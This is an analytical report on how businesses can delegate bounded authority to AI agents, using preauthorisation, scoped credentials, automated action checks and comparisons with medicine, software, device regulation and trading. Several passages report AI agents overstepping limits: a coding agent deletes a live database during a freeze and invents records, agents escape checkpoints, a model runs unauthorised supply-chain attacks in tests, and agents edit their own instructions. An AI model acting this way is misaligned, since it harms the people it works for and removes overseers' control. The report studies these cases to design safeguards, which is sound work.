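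The distinction is useful, but there is little evidence for Huang's account of the deletion as the product of many plausible steps that nobody challenged. A destructive command during a freeze is not a plausible step, and deleting a database doesn't take a long sequence of steps. Huang also claims that the agent invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage, whereas The Register lists the invented records as a separate error.

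Lemkin had, in effect, demanded approval of each action. The demand failed because it existed only as written instructions to the agent, and no program held back commands until he agreed. Replit also kept development and live data in one database, so an agent allowed to experiment could also destroy live data. SaaStr admits that it had never imagined the two shared a database. The case is therefore little evidence on whether approving each action is better than preauthorisation, but it is strong evidence that either needs enforcement outside the agent.

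Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized*, quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who called the database deletion unacceptable and said that it "should never be possible". Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Separation replaces a vague instruction to be careful with a condition that software can test, namely whether a command targets the development database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

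Some coding tools now ask users to approve a description of the finished result before the agent writes any code. Huang favours this approach and draws a stricter test from the framework by Tomašev and colleagues, under which an instruction defines a task only if someone can formally specify the expected outcome, and otherwise grants a licence. Taken literally, the test would rule out much useful work, since few people can formally specify a good report or a pleasant app. Specifying what the outcome must not include is often easier. For example, Lemkin could not have described his finished app exactly, but he could have required that the live database never lose a record without his approval, and a program could have enforced that.

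### Credentials that record the scope

A condition is easier to enforce if the service that carries out the action can read that condition. When an agent uses its owner's ordinary login, the service cannot distinguish the agent from its owner or determine what the agent is allowed to do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's AI agent that logs into a patient portal this way. The portal gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video that the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks.

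Their remedy builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard with which someone can, for example, let a calendar service read her bookings from an airline. They combine it with OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the user is. The user first signs in with an identity provider, such as Google, and registers her agent there. She then signs a delegation token, which refers to two others:

| Token | What it records |
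|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the delegator is |
| Agent-ID token | Which agent is acting, with details such as its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | That this user has authorised this agent, for what purpose and within what limits, when the authority expires and where to check whether she has revoked it |

The delegation token can also include an address where services log what the agent does. A service verifies all this before it grants access. In the shop's case, the payment company could confirm that the shop had authorised the agent and reject anything over the £50 limit.

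This would have helped PocketOS, whose token did not show what the company had created it for, but only if Railway had enforced the limits. South and colleagues accept that relying on other firms to enforce limits is a weakness. A token is also fixed when the user signs it. It can contain the £50 limit, but the payment program still has to check whether the warehouse has scanned a return.

South and colleagues expect verifiable tokens to make agency law's rule about apparent authority less important, because the other party can check what the agent may do. The tokens could also work against careless delegators. A shop that signed a token for refunds of up to £5,000 would probably struggle to argue that it meant £50.

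Tomašev and colleagues propose a related token for sub-delegation. Anyone who passes it on can add restrictions, so each agent in a chain can have less authority than the one before. For example, the refund agent could give a parcel-tracking agent a token that only allowed it to read delivery records.

### Approval by an automated check

Fixed conditions miss the customer whose kettle gave her a shock, and a clerk cannot read every message. A third option is for the shop to have another AI model review each payment before it goes through.

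Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code generally lets the agent read files and edit those inside its project without review. A separate model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, against a set of rules and what the user has asked for. This model does not see the agent's own explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops and asks a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

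Such a check lies between a clerk and a fixed condition:

| Function | A clerk approves each refund | Preauthorisation | Automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the facts | The clerk | A program, against written conditions | An AI model, from the information it receives |
| Exercising judgement | The clerk, every time | The manager, once | The model, every time, under rules that people wrote |
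| Answering for the decision | The clerk, if she has the time and information to judge | The manager who granted the authority | A person whom the shop has to name |

Because the model judges each case, it might notice the kettle. This also makes its answers less predictable than a fixed rule's, so the shop cannot calculate in advance how much it might let through. A sensible shop would keep the fixed limits and add the check inside them. The most it could lose in a day would still be £8,000, even if the check approved every bad payment.

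Whoever made the choice that led to an error in the check should be responsible for it. In auto mode, Anthropic writes the instructions for working out what a command actually does and what the user has authorised, and these are the same for everyone. Users can change which systems count as trusted, which actions the check blocks and which exceptions it allows. If the check misinterprets a plain command, that is a reason to hold the developer responsible. The deployer is at fault if the check lets data go to an outside server because the deployer listed that server as trusted.

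The deployer also decides whether to use the check for a given kind of action. Anthropic advises human review where the stakes are high, so a company that relied on auto mode for high-stakes actions could not easily blame the developer for the result. The shop's obligations to its customers stay the same in any case.

Someone in the shop has to answer for the check's error rate. She could measure it with the planted refunds that test the clerk, counting wrongly blocked refunds as well as wrongly approved ones. She should also ask whether the agent and the check run on the same model. If they do, they may misunderstand the same message in the same way, which would weaken the separation DeBardeleben recommends between proposing an action and approving it.

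### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

People take part in less of the work when actions are preauthorised or checked automatically. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that reliability alone cannot justify this, and that delegation is legitimate only if the people who delegate can still supervise, revise and judge what the system does for them. Mateescu sets five conditions and gives a question for assessing each.

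| Condition | Question | The invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Can users decide what they delegate, and change it? | Yes, through a written grant that the manager can amend |
| Bounded scope | Are there clear limits? | Yes, on actions, amounts and time |
| Intelligible oversight | Can users reconstruct what the system did and why? | Yes, if the record includes the result of each test |
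| Contestability | Can users interrupt, challenge or reverse its actions? | Partly, because money sent to the wrong card may not come back |
| Preservation of practical capacities | Can users keep the understanding and judgement they need? | Doubtful, because clerks no longer see ordinary refunds |

The authorisation condition excludes authority that comes from default settings or from consent to a platform's general terms, which makes it stricter than much current practice. Lemkin, for example, chose to use Replit's agent without knowingly choosing to let it work on live data.

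The conditions protect the delegator better than anyone else. Mateescu's questions are about users, and a customer whose refund went astray is not a user in this sense. The shop could meet all five conditions and still give her no way to complain. The conditions also don't require a named person to answer for the outcome, so the shop would still need its named grantor.

The condition about practical capacities adds most to the seven parts of a preauthorisation, but the evidence for it is limited. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which those who often used AI tools tended to score lower on critical thinking. Such a survey cannot show that the tools caused the lower scores, and Mateescu acknowledges that the survey did not cover agents.

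The mechanism is still plausible. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people who deal only with difficult cases lose the routine experience that helps them recognise when something is wrong. The shop's clerk would see 60 awkward requests a day and none of the 340 ordinary ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some work that an AI system could do. The hour a day that the clerk spends on 30 random payments could also give her that routine experience, provided she works out what each refund should have been before she looks at what the agent paid.

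## Preauthorisation in medicine, software, medical devices and trading

Hospitals, IT departments and stockbrokers approved whole classes of actions in advance long before AI agents existed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now does something similar for changes to medical devices that use AI. The four practices differ in what the approval covers, who signs it and how it ends, and one of them led to a well-known failure.

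### Patient group directions

In the UK, a nurse who is not qualified to prescribe normally needs a prescriber's authorisation before she can give a patient a prescription-only medicine. A patient group direction (PGD) removes that need for a stated medicine and a stated kind of patient. According to *Patient group directions*, official guidance last updated in 2017, a PGD must include the condition to be treated, the dose and the maximum total dose. It must also state which patients staff have to exclude, when they should ask a doctor and what records they should keep. A PGD resembles the invented shop's preauthorisation, except that a qualified professional, not a program, checks whether each case meets the conditions.

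Several people sign the direction, and each signature has a different meaning. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding roles and responsibilities of PGD signatories*, advice from an NHS body, explains that a doctor (or dentist) and a pharmacist are jointly responsible for the accuracy of the content. Someone else signs for the organisation to confirm that the direction is legal and that its authors followed the proper process. Preferably, that person has not helped to write the direction and does not work under it. The staff who use the direction also sign it.

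It is therefore fairly clear who has to explain a mistake. If a nurse gives the medicine to a patient whom the direction excludes, the nurse must explain it. If the direction fails to exclude patients with a well-known allergy, the doctor and the pharmacist must. In both cases the patient would usually claim compensation from the employer of the staff involved.

A patient group direction (PGD) expires no more than three years after authorisation. Signatories must alert one another to any change in guidelines, or in the medicine's licence, that might call for an earlier review or withdrawal. The PGD remains valid if a signatory leaves, because signatories sign as holders of a post. It can therefore stay in force after everyone who understood the reasons for it has gone.

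The NHS treats PGDs as an exceptional way to supply medicines. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Introduction to PGDs* quotes guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) that most patients should get medicines through an individual prescription or instruction. NICE reserves PGDs for limited situations in which they help patients without compromising safety and it is clear who is accountable. Medicines that need frequent dose changes or complex monitoring should not be included in a PGD.

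US hospitals use standing orders for similar purposes. Federal rules for hospitals in the Medicare programme require the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy to approve these orders and review them regularly. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also sign each use in the patient's record, so a doctor still sees every case, but may do so after the patient has had the medicine.

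The best evidence that these arrangements save time comes from emergency departments. In a randomised trial by Matthew Douma and colleagues, published in 2016, nurses in a Canadian department followed written protocols without waiting for a doctor. Patients with pain or fever received paracetamol a median of 186 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 76 to 296). The evidence on safety is less precise. *Identifying Barriers and Enablers for Nurse‐Initiated Care for Designing Implementation at Scale* cites several studies to support its statement that such care is safe for adults and children. *Exploring the implementation of nurses’ advanced competencies in emergency departments*, a review, mentions a study in which doctors judged over 95% of nurses' X-ray orders adequate. That is encouraging, but the wrong drug usually does more harm than an unnecessary X-ray.

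Preauthorisation saves time only if enough cases meet the conditions. Stevens, Mansel and Cutter (2024), in *Comparing independent prescribing to patient group direction use*, examined 397 patient records from a Welsh service that sees patients when GP surgeries are closed. Three paramedics could use 19 PGDs and could ask a prescriber for help with anything else. Three nurses in the same service were qualified to prescribe, and did so without help 99.3% of the time. The paramedics supplied 129 medicines:

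| How the paramedics supplied the medicine | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under a PGD, without help | 36 | 27.9% |
| With help, because no PGD covered the medicine | 30 | 23.3% |
| With help, because the PGD excluded the patient | 25 | 19.4% |
| With help, although a PGD would have allowed it | 22 | 17.1% |
| With help, for reasons the records do not make clear | 11 | 8.5% |
| Unclear whether they had help | 5 | 3.9% |

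The service had chosen the 19 PGDs for their usefulness, and they covered 99 of the 129 medicines patients needed. But the paramedics supplied only 36 of those 99 on their own, partly because the PGDs' conditions ruled out many patients and partly because the paramedics asked for help they didn't need. Stevens and colleagues assumed that each of the 88 requests for help took five minutes, which adds up to more than seven hours of doctors' time, but they did not time the requests. They also did not measure harm to patients, and three paramedics are too few to represent the profession.

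Even so, the study is a warning for the shop, which assumed that 340 of its 400 daily refund requests would meet its conditions. If only 28% did, the agent would pay 112 refunds and the clerk would spend 9 hours and 36 minutes a day on the other 288 requests.

Escalation can also change who is responsible. When a prescriber gives a paramedic a verbal order to supply a medicine, the prescriber takes over legal responsibility for the patient and the medicine. Similarly, a clerk who approves a refund that the agent passed to her would become answerable for it, provided she had the time and information to judge it.

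### Standard changes in software

IT departments have an equivalent of the PGD, which ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, calls a "standard" change. The change must be low-risk, well understood, documented and authorised in advance. Renewing a website's security certificate is a typical example. Once a manager or committee has approved the procedure, engineers can repeat it without further approval if they follow the written steps. The engineers answer for following the steps, and whoever approved the procedure answers for the steps themselves. If a standard change causes an outage, a sensible department withdraws its preauthorisation until someone has found the cause.

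Other changes may go to a change advisory board, a committee that meets to consider them. According to IT Revolution, a publisher of books on software management, such boards began by advising on changes with no track record but came to decide on most or all changes. O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)* points out that a large organisation can make hundreds of changes a day, and a weekly meeting cannot examine them all.

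The best-known research on whether outside approval helps is *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), by DORA, a research group at Google Cloud. DORA surveyed people who work in or near software teams and sorted their teams into four levels of performance based on how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes fail. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

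The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval boards than it seems. Two of the four measures are about speed, and waiting for a committee slows a team almost by definition. The survey covered a single point in time, so it cannot show whether boards make teams perform badly or organisations set up boards because their teams already do. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. It recruited respondents through email lists, social media and its own contacts, which probably attracted people who already favoured its methods.

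The finding about failed changes avoids the problem with speed, but the survey measured failures coarsely. Its best category covered every team whose changes failed 0% to 15% of the time. A board could have halved its team's failure rate from 4% to 2% without moving the team into another category.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing technology change* examined records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all the changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those that firms classed as major, which usually need a board's approval. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without review, so their higher incident rate does not show that the boards were useless. But a board that never rejects anything prevents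 failures only if it improves proposals or if the prospect of review makes engineers more careful.

Both studies also suggest that approval might do harm by making releases larger. If each release has to wait for a meeting, teams put more changes into it, which makes it harder to test and repair. DORA's data fitted this explanation, and the FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. But the firms that used DevOps most, the style of working that DORA promotes, had slightly more failed changes, though the FCA considered its sample too small for a firm conclusion.

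DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to run automated tests, have a colleague review each change and give risky changes more scrutiny. For the shop, this supports having a program check every payment and a clerk see the unusual ones, but not letting the agent approve its own work.

### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer that sells a medical device in the US generally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for makers of AI software, who may be able to improve it every few months with new data. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can instead describe future changes in its first application, for the FDA to authorise along with the device. The FDA finalised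 its guidance on this approach in December 2024 and issued a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises. They are easiest to follow with an invented device, a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans:

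- The description of modifications states what may change. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the program so that it also works with two other makes of scanner.
- The modification protocol states how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It might require the new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of its training.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It might consider whether better results on the new scanners would come at the expense of the old ones.

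If the new version finds only 93% of the strokes, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the program to look for tumours as well, it needs a new submission, because the device would have a new purpose. It would also generally need one to make a significant change that the plan does not describe or to alter the plan itself. The guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

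The FDA approves the test in advance, but the manufacturer runs it and decides whether the new version has passed. A company with a release date to meet has a reason to interpret a borderline result generously. The main protection is that the manufacturer must keep records the FDA can inspect. Unlike PGDs, the plans have no standard expiry date, so an approved change can remain available for as long as the device's authorisation lasts.

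The manufacturer stays responsible for the device's safety, but a patient may be unable to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Approval by a public authority can therefore leave the victim to bear the loss, which a shop manager's signature cannot do. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding route that generally does not give manufacturers this protection.

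Unlike the other three practices, a change control plan authorises new versions of a system instead of the individual actions it takes. The invented shop could have used one for its supplier's updates. The supplier might have agreed to release a new version only if that version sent all 10,000 test refunds to the right cards, and to ask the shop before making any other significant change. This would have caught the fault behind the thirty misdirected refunds only if the test cases included the situation that triggered it.

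### The market access rule and Knight Capital

Stockbrokers' computers send orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to an exchange. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on credit or capital. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders.

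So a broker approves every order within the limits in advance, without needing to know what the orders will be. It answers for its own orders and for any customer orders that reach the market through its access. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The authority has no expiry date, but the controls should stop further orders when the broker reaches a limit.

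On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital showed what can happen without such a stop. The SEC's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

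In July 2012, Knight's engineers prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme. Their new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it and kept sending orders that Knight's customers no longer needed. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, sold short another $3.15 billion, and lost over $460 million.

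Knight lacked an automatic link between a limit on the whole firm's capital and the program that sent the orders. The account where the unwanted shares began to collect had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that lagged behind the trades and did not display the limits. SMARS also did not check the orders it sent against the orders it had received.

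Knight's staff had chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency.

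The chief executive had signed the annual certification in March without noticing that it covered only whether Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not whether its controls complied. His signature made it clear who was answerable but did not improve the controls. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). That is less than 3% of what Knight lost in 45 minutes, so the loss surely deterred other brokers more.

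The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an earlier mistake. In October 2011, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The invented shop would respond just as narrowly if it taught its agent about shoe sizes but still set no daily limit.

### What the four practices have in common

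| Practice | What someone approves in advance | Who signs | Who answers for harm | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient group direction | A medicine for a defined group of patients | A doctor or dentist, a pharmacist, the organisation and the staff who use it | Authors for the content, staff for applying it, and usually their employer for compensation | Expires within three years, or earlier if guidance changes |
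| Standard change | A documented procedure | A manager or committee | Whoever approved the procedure, and the engineers who follow it | The department takes it off the list |
| Change control plan | Specified future versions of a device | The FDA, on the manufacturer's application | The manufacturer, with some limits on lawsuits | No standard expiry, but changes outside the plan need a new submission |
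| Market access rule | Any order within the broker's limits | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | The broker | Orders stop automatically at the limit |

None of the four gives general permission to do whatever seems useful. In each, an identifiable person or organisation answers for the approval, but some are more independent than others. The FDA has no stake in a device's sales, and the person who signs a PGD for the organisation should not be one of its authors. A broker chooses its own limits, as the shop would, so it can set them too high if it wants the business.

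The practices also differ in how conditions are checked. A nurse can look at the patient. A broker's system only compares numbers and cannot tell whether an order makes sense, but it can check every order before it goes out. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but reacted too slowly. The shop's agent makes small payments quickly, so its daily total should be checked automatically before each payment goes out, as brokers do with orders.

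### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The shop's refund agent fits these models fairly well because it does one job. A general-purpose agent, which might use a web browser and a command line for almost any office task, fits them much less well.

A PGD can name a medicine and a dose, but nobody can list every command that an agent might need to tidy up a customer database. It might merge records, delete them or write a new program to do either. With a short list of permitted commands, the agent will keep asking for help, as the Welsh paramedics did, but a list that lets it run any program excludes almost nothing. The effect of a command also depends on where it runs, so naming the command is not enough. Deleting a storage volume may be routine in a test system but disastrous in a live one, as it was at PocketOS.

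An agent can also take different steps in response to the same request on different occasions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an agent's next step depends on the web pages, files and error messages it has just read. This variation weakens the testing that standard changes and change control plans rely on. An ordinary program that handles a test case correctly will handle an identical case correctly next time. But if an agent takes a harmful step in one of every 200 attempts at the same task, a tester would have to repeat the task about 600 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that step at least once. A business running the task 340 times a day would see it more than once a day on average.

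The market access rule adapts best to such agents, because it limits the total effect of the orders without listing them. A business could similarly cap the money an agent spends, the emails it sends or the records it changes in an hour. This works only if every such action passes through a checkpoint that the agent cannot avoid, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped theirs. Caps also work only against harm that builds up over many actions. The agent at PocketOS needed a single command, so a cap on commands would not have saved the database. Actions like that need to be approved individually or blocked outright.

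PGDs have a safeguard that is harder to copy, which is the nurse's own judgement. If she notices that something is wrong in a case nobody foresaw when the direction was written, she can withhold the medicine even though every written condition allows it. She has professional training and could lose her registration if she ignored an obvious danger. A general-purpose agent will probably meet unforeseen cases more often than she does, and its delegator cannot assume that it will stop when the written conditions allow it to proceed.

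## Who should decide to expand an AI system's authority

A nurse who thinks a patient group direction should cover more patients cannot extend it herself, because the people who authorised it have to agree on a new version. The invented shop has no such procedure. Its refund agent has performed well for three months, and the head of customer service wants to raise the limit on each refund from £50 to £100. She could decide this alone, or the shop could give the decision to someone who does not run refunds, to the agent's supplier, or to an outsider.

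### Four candidates

The best argument for letting the manager decide is that she knows the work, including which returns the clerks find difficult and how the requests change after Christmas. She also has to answer for the agent's mistakes, and it would be odd to hold her accountable for a limit someone else set. But she gains from the expansion. If 20 of the 60 requests that now go to the clerk each day are for between £50 and £100, a higher limit could free up to 40 minutes of the clerk's time. Her budget would show that saving, but no budget records the trouble that a misdirected refund causes a customer.

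A risk department or a board committee does not benefit from the saving. It can also see across the organisation, and might notice that five departments have each given more power to agents that run on the same model. OpenAI set up such a body in September 2024, when it turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee with authority to delay launches. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, so it relies partly on information from the people whose plans it reviews. A risk department is also biased towards caution, because colleagues will blame it for a disaster it allowed but seldom for a saving it prevented.

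The developer can expand an agent's authority by changing the product's default settings. It sees failures across all its customers and can run tests that no shop could. Many users never change a default, so a cautious default protects people who haven't thought about it. But a developer usually earns more when customers use its agent more, and it lacks the standing to decide how much of the shop's money to risk. Dias Ferreira distinguishes the power to run an agent, which a vendor may have, from the mandate to act for someone, which the customer grants. A new default changes what the agent does without the customer granting anything.

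An outside evaluator or regulator has no product to sell and can contradict the developer. OpenAI claimed in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through their software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both OpenAI and the institute may be right, since the institute ran simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's claim would have had too favourable a view of the model.

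Outsiders also have conflicts of interest. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms, and a regulator, like a risk department, gets more blame for harm than for delay. Evaluators and regulators also know little about the shop's warehouse, and no regulator will review a decision as small as a £100 refund limit.

The shop's head of customer service should propose the change, and the finance director, who does not gain from it, should have to agree. The supplier and outside testers can tell them how the model behaves, but not how much the shop can afford to lose.

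### What a good record proves

The head of customer service will argue that the agent has made no mistakes. Suppose its true failure rate is *p*. The chance of finding no failures in *n* independent refunds is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate that fits a clean record is the one at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

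The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Refunds checked without an error | Upper bound on the failure rate | Most errors to expect at 340 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 34 a day |
| 300 | About 1% | 3 or 4 a day |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | One every three days |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | One a month |

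An agent that never failed would produce the same clean records, so the true error rate may be much lower than the bound. If the shop finds one error instead of none, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. One error in 3,000 refunds gives a bound of 0.16%, which is little reason for alarm.

Only refunds that someone has checked count towards *n*. The clerk checks 30 a day, so she needs 100 days to reach 3,000. When the agent's authority expires after 90 days, she will have checked 2,700, which gives a bound of 0.11%. The agent may have made another 27,900 refunds by then, but these don't count even if nobody has complained, because a customer who receives £45 for a £20 pair of shoes is unlikely to complain. The latest refunds should not count immediately either, because someone whose refund went to the wrong card may take weeks to report it.

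The refunds also have to be independent of one another. A fault in the warehouse scanner could cause fifty wrong payments in one afternoon and none for the rest of the year, so 3,000 refunds from a spring without incident would provide little evidence about such a fault.

The record is evidence only about refunds like those in it. None of the 3,000 was for more than £50, so the record can't be used to bound the failure rate for refunds of £500. That rate could well be higher, since a fraudster who would not post a box of sand for £45 might do it for £450. Even if the rate were 0.1%, 340 refunds of £500 a day would lose the shop up to £170 a day on average, compared with £6.80 when the average refund is £20.

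A new model needs its own track record, even if its name is similar to its predecessor's. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within scope, but Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short in that area.

New customers raise a similar problem. Suppose the shop starts selling to cafés, which buy forty mugs and return six. The agent's record with households may be good, but it includes only refunds for whole orders. Its conditions also allow only one refund per order, so they would not cover a second refund if a café returned two more mugs a week later.

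The escalation rule also makes the agent seem more capable than it is, because its record leaves out the awkward requests that go to the clerk. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for each kind of work, so that a good record in one kind would not count as evidence about another.

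The shop can collect the right evidence for a £100 limit without risking any money. For the 20 daily requests between £50 and £100, the agent could record what it would do while the clerk makes the actual decision without seeing its answer. After 15 days, she would have decided 300 requests. If the agent had made no mistakes on them, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1%, or one wrong payment of at most £100 every five days, which the finance director could reasonably accept.

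### Expansion by rule or by fresh decision

Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which agents with little reputation face strict transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. The shop could make this a fixed rule, for example by doubling the refund limit after every 3,000 checked refunds without an error.

With a fixed rule, everyone knows the standard before the results arrive, so a manager cannot lower it after a good week. A company with 200 agents could apply the rule to all of them, whereas 200 separate reviews would probably be hasty. A rule is also better than drifting into automatic approval, as people often do with experience, because somebody at least chose the rule.

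But five doublings would take the limit from £50 to £1,600 with too little evidence about the larger refunds. Suppose 6% of refunds exceed £50 after the first doubling. The next 3,000 checked refunds would include only 180 of these, giving an upper bound of 1.7% on their error rate, yet the rule would raise the limit to £200 based on all 3,000. The rule would also give the manager a reason not to look very hard for errors, because undetected errors do not stop the limit from rising.

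A fresh decision lets somebody ask what has changed since the last one, but pressure and habit can influence it. A finance director who sees the same request every quarter may end up approving almost everything, as happened with the boards the Financial Conduct Authority studied.

The choice should depend on how far the new cases resemble the old ones.

| Proposed expansion | What the shop's record covers | A sensible way to decide |
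|---|---|---|
| Raise the daily total from £8,000 to £10,000 on the same conditions | The same kind of refund | A fixed rule, once the record reaches an agreed size |
| Raise the limit from £50 to £100 | Only smaller refunds | A fresh decision, after a trial alongside the clerk |
| Move to a new version of the model | Only the old version | A fresh decision, after repeating the tests |
| Accept requests from cafés | Only households | A fresh decision, after a trial with a few cafés |

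The FDA's change control plans draw a similar line between changes agreed in advance and a new purpose for the device.

### Why the agent should not widen its own authority

An agent may have useful information about its limits. The refund agent could report that it passed 600 requests to the clerk last month only because they were slightly over £50, and that she approved nearly all of them. That would be a good reason for the managers to consider a higher limit, but not a reason to let the agent raise the limit itself.

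The shop sets a limit because the agent may misjudge a case. If the agent can decide when the limit applies, the same misjudgement that leads it to make a wrong payment can also lead it to decide that the limit doesn't apply. Letting the agent expand its own authority would also conflict with the principle, set out by Bucci and Lu, that no automated system generates authority of its own.

An agent with no hidden aim may still take more power than its task requires, because broad access is often the easiest way to finish a job. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked its model Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, which would presumably have made the billing data readable. Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, blocked it because the role went far beyond the request.

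An agent can also widen its authority indirectly. It might treat a user's repeated approvals as standing permission, or edit the file that contains its instructions, as the agents in *Agents of Chaos* were able to do. Dias Ferreira argues that without an explicit mandate, the continuous presence of a personal assistant that stays with someone all day and adapts to her can drift towards unbounded autonomy. The shop should therefore keep the payment program's settings, the log and the choice of which refunds to check out of the agent's reach. Otherwise the agent could influence the record that the managers base their decision on.

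Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and companies can add their own prohibitions. A user who wants a prohibited action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, so a person decides whether to make an exception. This protection depends on auto mode's check recognising the action.

Emergencies are the best objection to a ban on AI systems expanding their own authority. If a building's AI system detects a fire, it would be absurd for it to leave the doors locked until a manager replied. But the building's owner can foresee fires and authorize the system in advance to unlock the doors if a smoke detector goes off. The system would then be using authority that a person had already given it. For emergencies that nobody foresaw, the delegator has to weigh the harm that waiting could cause against the risk that the system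 will wrongly conclude that there is an emergency.

### Passing authority to another agent

An agent that cannot raise its own limit could get around that limit by handing the work to another agent with a higher one. Tomašev and colleagues therefore hold that an agent should pass on only the part of its authority that the sub-task needs. If a fraudster took control of a parcel-tracking agent that could only read delivery records, they could not issue refunds.

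The rule has to apply to the total authority granted as well as to each grant. Suppose the refund agent may pay £8,000 a day and divides its work among four helpers. If each helper also has a limit of £8,000, none has more authority than the refund agent, but together they could pay £32,000 a day. The shop could prevent this by limiting each helper to £2,000 or by counting all four helpers' payments towards a single £8,000 limit.

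Being allowed to do a task also doesn't make an agent fit to choose who else should do it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent that is good at refunds may be poor at judging whether another agent is trustworthy, in which case an outside verifier would have to approve any transfer of permissions first.

In their account, each party is liable to the one that delegated work to it. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, A has no contract with C. When C's mistake causes a loss, A claims against B, and B seeks compensation from C. B cannot excuse itself by blaming C. B should also check C's work and sign a report on it, so that A can rely on B's checking instead of watching C.

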